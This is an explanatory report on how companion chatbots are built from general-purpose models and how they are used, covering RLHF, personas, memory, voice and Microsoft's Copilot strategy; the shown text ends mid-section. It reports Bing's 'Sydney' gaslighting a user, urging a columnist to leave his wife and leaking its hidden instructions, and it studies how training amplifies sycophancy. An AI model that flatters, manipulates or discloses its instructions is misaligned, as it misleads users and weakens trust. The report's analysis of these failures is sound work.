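# Companion chatbots built on general-purpose AI models: design, reliability and manipulation

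## What is a companion chatbot built on a general-purpose model?

A companion chatbot is a chat program designed, sold or used as an ongoing personal relationship as well as a tool. Most have a warm manner and remember the user, and some add a voice or an animated face. Each runs on a large language model, a program that generates text. Products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot run on general-purpose models, which their developers trained for many uses, so the same assistant can rewrite a tenancy letter and keep someone company through a bad night.

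People confided in chatbots decades before chatbots could write well. In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements back into questions. People told it intimate things despite this simple method, which disturbed Weizenbaum. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as a companion, and its engineers judged it partly by how many turns a conversation lasted. Replika followed in 2017 as a dedicated companion app (a product whose main purpose is a simulated relationship). Its users name an avatar and choose whether it plays a friend or a romantic partner. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) traces Replika's growth from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM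 Chat Logs* (2026) gives the company's own count for 2025 as more than 40 million. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general tool, but some users made it a companion. Inflection and Microsoft later marketed their general assistants, Pi and Copilot, explicitly as companions.

### From language model to chat product

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. After "I can't sleep before my", a model might give "exam" a high probability, "scan" a lower one and "giraffe" almost none. The software picks one token, adds it to the string and runs the function again. A two-hundred-word reply takes a few hundred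 rounds.

Developers usually train the model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer the user; given a sentence about a sleepless night, it might produce the next line of a forum post. In post-training, developers train the model to respond. They may train it on example queries paired with ideal replies, or have a second model grade its replies and adjust it to produce replies that earn higher grades. They also train it to avoid replies they consider harmful. The criteria chosen for a good reply shape the chatbot's manner as much as its accuracy.

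The last component is the system prompt, the company's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's messages. If the product has a memory, the software also adds stored facts about the user. The model receives one long string containing the instructions, the remembered facts, the conversation so far and the new message. A company can rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model. OpenAI occasionally updates both the model and the system prompt behind ChatGPT, so the chatbot's manner can change from one day to the next even if the user has changed nothing.

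### Four products from one model

Suppose someone types "I can't sleep before my scan tomorrow" into four products that all run on the same model. The message contains no question and no request, so each product has to supply its own idea of what the person wants. (The replies described here are invented for illustration.)

A task assistant has a system prompt about getting work done, and often little memory. It would probably treat the message as a problem to solve and suggest dimming the lights, getting up for a while if sleep doesn't come, and checking the appointment letter for instructions about eating. It might then offer to draft questions for the doctor.

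A general assistant that a company offers as a companion can give all of that advice, but it would address the user's worry first. If its memory includes a note that the scan is a follow-up to one last spring, it can mention that unprompted. It would probably end by asking which part of tomorrow feels worst. The user could then ask how an MRI machine works or get help with a spreadsheet, and the chatbot would keep the same persona (its stable manner and character).

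In a dedicated companion app, the product is the relationship between the user and the chatbot. The reply to the sleepless user might come from a character with a name, a face and a history with that user, and might consist entirely of reassurance and a promise to stay up. The character could also send an unprompted message the next afternoon asking how the scan went. *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill's paper for the American Institute for Boys and Men, includes a similar line among its samples of what such apps produce: "I remember you were worried about that test".

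AI search answers a query from retrieved web pages and links to them. Here the person would get a short summary about sleeping badly before a medical appointment, with links to hospital or health-service pages. Anyone who typed the same words would get much the same summary.

The model does not restrict a product to one of these forms. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature, lists standalone apps, tools inside browsers and search engines, social media features and video game characters among the packages for the same technology. A product can also change form during a conversation. ChatGPT, for example, can search the web. Information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of its messages in the year to mid-2025, and Chatterji and colleagues regard this use as a very close substitute for web search. A user might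 talk about being frightened and, ten minutes later, look up a clinic's opening hours in the same window.

### How much of the use is companionship?

The companies hold the conversations, so they have the most direct evidence. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. No person read the messages. Software removed identifying details, then a smaller OpenAI model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers tested this classifier against human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. "Relationships and personal reflection" made up 1.9% of messages, and "games and role play" 0.4%.

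These shares are by topic, though, and companionship is not really a topic. A single question about how to apologise to a sister counts towards the 1.9%, but football chat probably doesn't, even from someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening because nobody else is home. The scan message could easily be counted under "health, fitness, beauty, or self-care", which the study treats as practical guidance. The study also sorts messages by intent, which gives a much looser upper figure. In 11% of messages, the user was expressing something and wanted neither information nor a task done. That share rose from just under 8% in July 2024 to 13.8% by late June 2025, but it presumably includes many thank-yous. The sample also leaves out self-declared under-18s and deleted conversations, and people may well delete their most intimate conversations more often than others.

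*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. A classifier removed content creation, such as stories and cover letters, then labelled the rest, allowing several labels per conversation. Its appendix defines companionship as the user seeking friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or mutual emotional connection. The study found that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning driven by an emotional or psychological need, and most of those concerned advice or coaching. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Romantic and sexual role play made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training that discourages it, so the figure is a poor guide to products with looser rules.

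The 2.9% figure is less precise than it looks. In a check of 100 conversations, human raters agreed with the classifier's choice of conversation type 84.3% of the time. Small errors matter when a category is this rare. A classifier that wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in a hundred as affective would add about a percentage point to the figure. The count also misses some conversations, since 14% of those that mattered emotionally to the user in a separate sample fitted none of Anthropic's categories. Many of these were requests for medical information, which Anthropic had excluded on purpose, and the scan message might have been left out for the same reason.

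Newer figures don't directly extend either series. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.9%, because the later study counted one conversation per user, included decisions about money and legal trouble, and didn't look for companionship. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still found practical guidance, writing and information-seeking to be the most common uses. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which sorted participants' conversations by the role they gave the chatbot, found that the companion role was less frequent than the others but rose gradually over the period. A high share of those companion conversations concerned mental health.

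ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to some 50 million messages a day. OpenAI now says more than a billion people use ChatGPT. If only one in a hundred of them relied on it as a companion, that would be ten million people.

Counting people instead of messages also produces higher shares, because someone who confides in a chatbot twice a month but uses it for work every day sends few confiding messages relative to their total. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% (around eleven million people) for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). JCOTS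 cites a combined Pew figure of 14%, apparently the sum of the 10% and the 4%, which would double-count anyone who does both.

Other surveys report higher figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites several, including one in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and another in which 8% of UK adults used it weekly for "emotional purposes." Differences in wording and time frame probably explain much of the spread. The highest claim, that therapy and companionship are the leading use of generative AI, comes from a 2025 analysis by Marc Zao-Sanders, and JCOTS repeats it. Zao-Sanders collected posts and articles by hand from places such as Reddit and Quora. Chatterji and colleagues think this gave an unrepresentative picture, and they are surely right about the ranking, because people are much more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about using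 one to reformat a table.

### Do companions form a separate category?

JCOTS defines a companion chatbot as one that a company designs and markets for emotional support or social interaction, and a general-purpose chatbot as one built mainly for tasks. But it concludes that separating companion chatbots from other chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the harms come from the language model and from design features such as simulated empathy, flattery and prompts to keep talking. General-purpose chatbots have these features too, and they account for most of the emotional use.

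Usage data strongly support that last step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body cited by JCOTS, found that around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year, mostly general ones; only 5% used products marketed for companionship. ChatGPT was the favourite "companion" in a UK survey of 13- to 17-year-olds about AI companions. US regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reported that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into chatbots acting as companions, and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information.

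Gill distinguishes AI companions from general assistants, a distinction JCOTS rejects. Gill defines an AI companion as a system that adapts to the user's emotional state, seeks out and sustains contact, and presents itself as a kind of person who cares. ChatGPT and Claude fall outside the definition because companions "are designed for attachment, not just engagement". The first two properties no longer separate the products very well, because general assistants now remember past conversations and, as JCOTS notes, developers across the industry train their models' tone to make them more appealing. The third property separates them better, since a named character that professes loyalty differs from a polite, helpful assistant even if both run on the same model.

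JCOTS itself also reports evidence that the difference has consequences. Researchers posed as adolescents in crisis, with scenarios such as suicidal thoughts and sexual assault, and tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and gave specific referrals for help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 22.2% and 11.1% for the companions. This large gap is evidence against the idea that the distinction is meaningless, and JCOTS accepts that companions bring heightened risks. A product's type helps predict how it will behave, but JCOTS's conclusion still holds in a narrower form, because a rule that covered only dedicated companion apps would miss most of the people who use chatbots for companionship.

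Manoli and colleagues offer a third view, in which companion and assistant are two ends of a spectrum. They surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. As expected, people used ChatGPT more for productivity and Replika more for emotional and social purposes. But some people had Replika help with their writing, and some confided in ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly from online groups devoted to each chatbot, so the study shows that the overlap exists among enthusiasts but not how common it is among everyone else.

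A person's use can also move along that spectrum over time. Anthropic noticed that long coaching and counselling conversations with Claude occasionally turned into companionship. JCOTS describes a six-month interview-style study that found the same shift and called it "relational drift". Participants began with tasks, their exchanges grew more intimate, and some became emotionally dependent on the product.

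## How is a general-purpose model turned into a companion?

A company builds a companion from a general-purpose model in layers. It uses post-training to give the model a certain manner, writes a system prompt, lets users adjust the style and adds a memory. It may also add a voice, a face and the ability to message the user first. Post-training changes the model itself, while most of the other layers change only the text that goes into the model or how the reply reaches the user.

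Suppose a user types: "I told my brother he never helps with Dad, and he hung up on me. I was right, wasn't I?" The user wants a verdict, but the chatbot has only one side of the story. (The replies to this message are invented for illustration.)

### Post-training: examples, ratings and the reward model

Post-training often starts with examples of good replies. If the examples tend to acknowledge feelings and ask a question, the model will probably do the same when a user describes an upsetting phone call: "That sounds like a painful call. What did he say before he hung up?"

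Good examples take a long time to write, and recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, so developers also collect ratings. A rater reads a message with two possible replies and picks the better one. For the message about the quarrel, reply A might be "You were right. You've carried this alone, and he needed to hear it." Reply B might be "He may well do too little, but 'never' probably stung. Is there anything he does do?"

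From many such choices, the developers train the model that grades replies, called a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard method. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.) The reward model has to predict the raters' choices from the difference between the two scores:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

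If replies A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. For that probability to be 60%, A must score about 0.41 more than B. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible across the whole collection. The model can then score replies that no person has rated.

Next, the developers train the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose the model originally gave a flattering reply, A, 30% of the time and another reply, B, 70% of the time. If 60% of raters preferred A and its score is about 0.41 higher than B's, A's share rises to 39% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 5, which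 is well above the share of raters who preferred it.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the model's original replies, the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × score). They study sycophancy, but the theorem covers any measurable feature of a reply, including a sympathetic opening or an exclamation mark. A chatbot can therefore become warmer without anyone at the company deciding it should, if raters slightly prefer warm replies. The shift is small if the original model almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. When training pushes strongly towards high scores, a few replies with very high scores can affect the result more than the average score does. Real training only approximates the formula, but in the paper's experiments, score differences between replies with and without the behaviour were common and shifted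 the models' behaviour in every configuration. If the approval comes from users themselves, training can reward manipulation as well as a particular tone, as a later section explains.

Developers can also train a model to take on a chosen character. The large companies don't publish their full methods, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version, tested on three small models. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as one about being unafraid to tease gently. A separate "teacher" model received the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without the statements, and training pushed it towards the teacher's replies and away from its own. The small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself,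 and the researchers used these for a final round of training.

The training mostly changed the models' manner. Asked where to buy steroids, one model declined under each of several personas, but the sarcastic version joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches. The researchers also measured which traits each trained model tended to adopt when given a choice of two. The "loving" persona, written to validate feelings, became gentle and contemplative. The "flourishing" persona, written to tell hard truths for people's good, leaned more towards ethics and less towards sycophancy. After the quarrel, the loving persona might say how much the user obviously cares about Dad, while the flourishing one might say that "never" was unfair and that the user should ring back. Both replies are kind, so a company that wants a kind chatbot still has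 to decide whether it should favour validating feelings or telling hard truths.

Users notice changes at this layer. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the new version of ChatGPT's most-used model as "warmer", and the company said users had told it that AI should be enjoyable to talk to. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), people had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and openly rebelled when it changed.

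### The system prompt

The system prompt can correct habits left over from training. In the prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic told the model never to start a response by describing a question or idea with a positive adjective such as good, great or fascinating (quoted in Berrick and Gray, 2025, *Concepts in AI Governance*). Anthropic presumably wrote that line because the model tended to do this.

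These instructions are written in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for developers who build products on its models, includes a sample persona that avoids emojis, says when it is unsure and doesn't force its own style onto documents it writes for the user. A company building a companion might instead write: "Be warm. Acknowledge feelings before giving advice. Don't take sides in a dispute when you have heard only one." With that prompt, the reply about the quarrel might become: "Being hung up on hurts, especially when you're worn out. I can't tell from here who was right, but I can help you work out what to say to him next."

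Users usually notice only the resulting persona, not how it was made. A persona set by a system prompt is easier to break than one trained into the model. Maiya and colleagues sent their models messages designed to make them drop the persona, and the trained personas held up better than the prompted ones.

### Personalities the user can choose

ChatGPT also lets users choose among prepared styles. As of September 2026, OpenAI's help page listed a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The page gives sample replies to someone worried because a friend read their message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly reply compares the worry to a loose tooth that the mind keeps poking, and the Cynical reply is that people ghost their own laundry for longer. All three convey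 that an hour's silence means very little.

For the quarrel, the Efficient style might produce "'Never' is probably inaccurate. Apologise for the word, then ask for specific help." The Friendly style might take four sentences to give the same advice and ask how the user is coping. OpenAI says the choice of style changes neither the model's abilities nor its safety rules. The chosen style also doesn't apply to everything the chatbot writes. If the user asks for a text message to send to the brother, the message should suit the request and the context, even if the conversation is full of jokes.

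Since December 2025, users have also been able to turn individual traits up or down, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, each with a "more", "default" or "less" setting. Its sample answers about preparing for a job interview give similar advice at every setting, but the warm one opens with "You've got this", a small prediction about someone the model has no information about. Even a tone setting can therefore change what a reply claims.

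In 2024 Google announced a more open-ended option called Gems, customised versions of Gemini that users create by describing a role and a manner, such as an upbeat running coach. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users of Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, can set how the agent communicates.

### Personality and personalisation

Berrick and Gray, of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, distinguish personality from personalisation, which these products tend to mix. Personality is the set of human-like traits a system displays, such as being friendly, concise or sceptical. Personalisation is the adaptation of a system to one person's preferences, behaviour, history or context. A chatbot with a strong personality can still treat every user identically, and one that knows a great deal about a user can show little personality.

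A chatbot's personality and the facts it stores about a user overlap in practice. ChatGPT users choose a personality, such as Friendly, in a menu called "Personalization", and that choice is itself a fact about the user. Stored facts can also alter the personality. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious, professional replies may override the style a user has selected.

The distinction between personalisation and personality is still useful because they raise different problems and need different remedies. Berrick and Gray link personalisation mainly to privacy and consent, and personality to over-reliance, emotional dependency and manipulation. A user who deletes every stored fact will still be talking to a warm chatbot. Switching the chatbot from Friendly to Efficient makes it brisk but does not delete stored facts, such as details about the user's family.

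Personalisation can also draw on data from outside conversations. Google announced in March 2025 that Gemini could connect to a user's other Google services, starting with Search. Someone who had spent the week searching for care homes might then bring up the quarrel and get a reply about the cost of residential care, even though they hadn't mentioned it in their message.

### How memory works

Most personalisation in a companion comes from memory. OpenAI has described ChatGPT's version in some detail, and the process has four steps.

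The first is extraction. ChatGPT's original memory, launched in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the user saying "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out useful context from past chats without being asked. It released a much more capable version in June 2026. From the conversation about the quarrel, the system might extract that the user's father needs care, that the user provides most of it, and that the user has fallen out with a brother called Tom. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region.

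The software then stores what it has extracted. The older system keeps a list of separate items, while the newer one, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, writes a continuous prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Both store memories as text, and saving them doesn't retrain the model, though OpenAI may separately use chats and memories for training if the user has left that setting on. ChatGPT keeps saved memories apart from the chat history, so deleting the conversation about Tom doesn't necessarily delete the note about him.

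When a new message arrives, the software has to select which stored notes are relevant. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when context seems likely to improve the answer. A common technique for this step, retrieval-augmented generation, converts each stored note and each new message into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then fetches the notes whose numbers are closest to the message's. "He still hasn't rung" might therefore bring up the note about Tom, even though the message doesn't name him.

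Finally, the software inserts the selected notes into the model's input. The model has no other record of the earlier chats. If the notes include an offer Tom made in October, the model could reply to the message about the quarrel with "Is this about the hospital runs again? You told me Tom had offered to do Thursdays. Did that fall through?"

In this case memory makes the chatbot less flattering, because the stored fact contradicts "never". Memory can also have the opposite effect. Berrick and Gray warn that a system tailored to a user may pick up the user's biases and reinforce them. A profile that records ten complaints about Tom and none of his favours would make "You were right" seem well informed.

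### How memory goes wrong

Saved facts can become outdated. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions being in Singapore, flies home, asks for a takeaway that is still open and gets a list of places in Singapore. Notes can also contradict each other. Another OpenAI example, quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, is "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". The newer system is supposed to revise notes as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI reports that this substantially improved results on its own tests of time-sensitive questions. Family news is probably harder to keep current than travel plans, because a quarrel has no set end date. If the user and Tom make up and nobody tells ChatGPT, it will still have a note that they aren't speaking.

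The system can also infer things that were never true. Berrick and Gray give the example of a chatbot that concludes someone has a low income because of where they live. Conversations also give a skewed picture of a user's life, because people have more reason to describe a row with a brother than an uneventful phone call with him. A profile built from chats may therefore overstate how badly the two get on.

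Showing users these inferences also causes problems. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing, said that when his team first added memory, they planned to let people see and edit their profiles. But people reacted badly to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team "had to hide it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT does show users a summary they can correct, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or derived from sources it doesn't display individually. Caswell (2026) points out this gap in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, and adds that the profile can include things the user never typed. Users can't correct mistakes in entries they can't see, and the entries most likely to offend are presumably among those a company would be most tempted to leave out.

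A chatbot can still use an accurate fact in the wrong context. Berrick and Gray describe an assistant that includes someone's health status in a message to a work colleague. Similarly, a user might ask a companion for a cheerful invitation to Dad's birthday and get a draft that alludes to the argument.

ChatGPT users can keep a project's memory separate from everything else, or open a temporary chat, which by default neither uses existing memories nor creates new ones. The "Don't mention this again" option makes references to a fact less frequent but leaves the original source in place. To remove a fact fully, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then clear the fact from the summary, files and connected apps. Meta's Muse also accepts requests to forget specific things, according to *Introducing Muse* (2026).

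### Voice and face

A voice adds timing and tone to the words. When a chatbot says aloud that the user's call with Tom sounds painful, a pause or softer delivery can make the sentence seem more sincere than it would as text. Companies choose voices with this in mind. Berrick and Gray quote OpenAI's 2025 descriptions of ChatGPT voices, which read like character sketches. Arbor is "Easygoing and versatile" and Maple is "Cheerful and candid".

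OpenAI has since extended this layer, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In October 2026 it released an updated speech model, GPT-Live-1.1, with more natural accents and a wider range of short phrases to fill the silence while it searches. It also added voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish. Limits set in September let subscribers to the mid-priced Plus plan talk for up to three hours a day.

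Some chatbots have a face or avatar for the user to look at while they talk. Microsoft's Copilot has an optional animated character, Mico, which reacts and changes colour during voice conversations. Muse users can name their agent and create an avatar for it. In July 2025, xAI added animated companion characters to its Grok app, including Ani, a young woman drawn in anime style. An expression of concern suggests that someone is listening and cares about what happened, even if the wording of the reply about Tom stays the same. Plain text has to convey that concern in words.

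### Messages the user didn't ask for

A language model produces text only when software runs it, which in an ordinary chat happens when the user sends a message. For an unprompted message, a timer or an event such as an incoming email triggers the run instead, and the software gives the model instructions and stored facts.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a preview of Pulse with the words "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Pulse did research on its own and delivered updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations. On 28 October it began letting some US subscribers exchange texts with their dots through the phone's normal messaging system. A dot can text first, and it has the same memory in texts as in the ChatGPT app. Muse also makes suggestions unprompted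 and can act on details a person mentioned only once.

These companies present the feature mainly as help with tasks. Muse might suggest a dinner-party menu that suits guests' dietary restrictions. But the same feature could text a user "Did you manage to speak to Tom?" the morning after the quarrel. Some users would be touched, as if a friend had remembered, while others would find it creepy. Even before dots and Muse, Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported complaints that ChatGPT's persistent memory felt intrusive. Muse users can adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

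Unprompted messages also make faults in the chatbot's memory harder to avoid. In an ordinary chat, an outdated note about Tom does no harm until the user says something that brings it up. A chatbot that can write first might ask about the quarrel weeks after the brothers have made up.

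## Why have companies sold assistants as companions, and how do these differ from AI search?

Since early 2023, companies have sold chatbots built on general-purpose models as answer engines, which search the web and reply in sentences, and as companions, which are meant to know the user and be pleasant to talk to. Microsoft has tried both, at times in the same product, and by late 2026 it was selling its main assistant mostly for office work.

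### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

Microsoft began with an answer engine, a chatbot it added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot used an OpenAI model that could read search results and cite them. When one early tester asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film wasn't out, then told him he had not been a good user. Other people got it to reveal its hidden instructions, which contained its internal codename, Sydney. In a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

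Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to pick up the tone of whoever was talking to it. Within days the company capped conversations at five turns, saying that most people found their answers within that limit. The cap was reasonable for a search engine but far too low for a companion. Many users complained, some because they missed Sydney, and Microsoft soon began raising it. The company had already said that people were using the chat for social entertainment, which it hadn't fully foreseen.

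### Pi

The start-up Inflection designed its chatbot Pi (short for "personal intelligence") to be a companion. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded Inflection and, earlier, the AI laboratory DeepMind, launched Pi in May 2023. Inflection described Pi as kind and supportive, and didn't design it to write code or term papers. Suleyman argued in interviews that using a search engine was already a slow, awkward kind of conversation, in which people type a few words, scan some links and try again. Inflection intended Pi to do the same job by talking with them.

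In March 2024 Inflection reported that its chatbot, Pi, had six million monthly users. The average conversation lasted 33 minutes, and about 60% of the people who talked to Pi in a given week came back the next. Inflection presented the length of these conversations as good news, whereas in a search product it would suggest that users were struggling to find what they needed.

Inflection found it easier to get people to talk to Pi than to make money from it. That same month, according to Neowin, Microsoft hired Suleyman to lead a new division, Microsoft AI, and most of Inflection's staff went too. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. It kept Pi online as a smaller part of the company and announced limits on free use that August.

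### Copilot as a companion

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat "Copilot" in late 2023 and relaunched the consumer version in October 2024. In the letter that opens Microsoft's *An AI companion for everyone*, Suleyman wrote that Copilot would be "in your corner". It would eventually accompany people to a doctor's appointment and take notes, he said, and it would be there in the evening to talk through a difficult decision. The product team promised encouragement as well as information and recommended the new voice mode for venting after a hard day. Microsoft's terms of use later described Copilot as being for entertainment purposes only.

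In the same announcement, Microsoft introduced Bing generative search, which reviews many sources and builds a page of results for each query. Microsoft was still offering an answer engine, but mainly under the Bing brand, while it presented Copilot more as a warm companion.

Kantrowitz reported in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, an interview published in April 2025, that Suleyman expected Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others to build much the same assistant, so Microsoft would stand out by its personality and tone. Suleyman said most consumers care about tone, and he described his staff as "personality engineers". He said a tool does exactly what its user directs, whereas a companion changes with the user and sometimes takes the initiative.

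He gave the example of a 67-year-old woman whose front door bubbled each time she repainted it. She phoned Copilot and had a long conversation about how to sand it. Later, at the hardware shop, she forgot which paint to buy and called again. AI search could have answered both questions, but she would have had to turn each into a query, and it probably wouldn't have left her feeling, in her word, "unblocked".

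Suleyman ruled out romance. Microsoft ran software that detected flirtation and changed the subject. When Kantrowitz asked whether he would accept losing customers who wanted a deeper relationship, Suleyman answered that Microsoft wouldn't build one. He was offering a supportive acquaintance, a narrower product than the romantic partner some dedicated companion apps sell.

Microsoft pitched Copilot most fully as a companion in October 2025, when it released 12 new features. They included long-term memory, an animated character called Mico and a conversation style called "real talk" that challenges the user's assumptions. Group chats for up to 32 people were meant to keep users in touch with each other as well as with the chatbot. The release also brought AI search back into the companion with Copilot Search, which shows AI answers with citations alongside traditional results.

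### Copilot goes back to the office

Microsoft's retreat began five months later, in March 2026, when Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Suleyman told staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that the company would combine its consumer and business Copilot teams. Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of the combined product and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models. Nadella wrote about productivity, and neither man used the word "companion" in his message.

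In August 2026 Microsoft started merging its consumer and enterprise Copilot apps. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, reported that most of the changes would affect consumers, who would lose group chat, podcasts and the Deep Research feature. The character Mico also began to disappear from voice conversations, account by account. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, Mico continues as a tutor in Learn Live, where it has more to react to, and the company has applied what it learned about warmth from Mico to the rest of Copilot. Bishop (2026), in *Farewell, Mico*, placed it alongside Bob, Clippy and Cortana, earlier Microsoft characters that didn't last.

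The redesigned app followed in September. Andreou's colleague Annie Pearl called it an "all-in-one productivity suite" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*). It works inside Excel and Word, and its Autopilot feature uses an agent to follow up on deadlines and remind colleagues of their commitments. Users can still name the agent, but they also assign it a role and a goal. By November, Spataro was presenting Copilot as "intelligence built for work" (Spataro, 2026, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*).

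Microsoft had strong business reasons to change course, so its decision doesn't prove that people didn't want a companion from it. Only 4.5% of Microsoft 365 users were paying for Copilot (Constantin, 2026, *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*), and OpenAI and Anthropic were pursuing the same corporate customers. Nadella told investors in July that the business service had passed 30 million paid seats. Engineering work on that service probably earned more than work on Mico's appearance. Meta, which had no office software to protect, aimed its Muse agent at consumers, and Herrera describes its early results as a success.

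### How Google and OpenAI arrange search and chat

Google keeps its answer engine and its assistant in separate places. Its search engine offers AI Overviews, which are summaries above the usual results, and AI Mode, which answers at greater length and takes follow-up questions. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described the two as one search experience. The Gemini app stands apart, and Google counts its users separately. In mid-2026, according to The Decoder, the app had 950 million monthly users and AI Mode had more than a billion. (Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the app had passed a billion too.)

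OpenAI combines a companion and AI search in ChatGPT. It searches the web when a question seems to need it or when the user asks, and adds links to the reply. Its persona and memory stay the same when it searches.

This is convenient, but it makes it harder to notice where a claim comes from. Users of AI search expect sources and can see when they are missing. In a long, friendly conversation, the software may base one answer on a page it has just retrieved and the next on the model's training alone, in the same tone. Links are the main clue, but search answers that include them can still be wrong (the next section gives the error rates).

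The table sets out the typical differences. Its last column relies on what the companies have said or chosen to report.

| Form | Sources shown | Tone | Memory | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search, such as Google's AI Mode | Links to web pages as a matter of course | Mostly neutral | Less central, but the user can connect Gmail, Photos and Drive | People use search more, and search revenue grows |
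| General assistant with search, such as ChatGPT | Links when it searches, often none otherwise | A default style or one the user picks | Saved facts and past chats | The user finishes the task and comes back |
| Assistant sold as a companion, such as Copilot in 2024–25 | Citations for searches and some health answers, none for encouragement | Warm and supportive, with some disagreement | Major facts about the user's life, and past chats | The user feels supported and forms a lasting relationship |

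The memory column is changing fastest. According to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), Google has updated its privacy policy so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape the ads in AI Mode. A search engine that has processed someone's email has at least as much information about them as many companions do, although it doesn't ask about their feelings.

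### What subscriptions and advertising reward

If two ChatGPT subscribers pay the same fee, but one sends ten messages a month and the other sends a thousand, the second costs OpenAI far more in computing. A flat subscription therefore gives a company a reason to stop people cancelling, but no direct reason to prolong their conversations.

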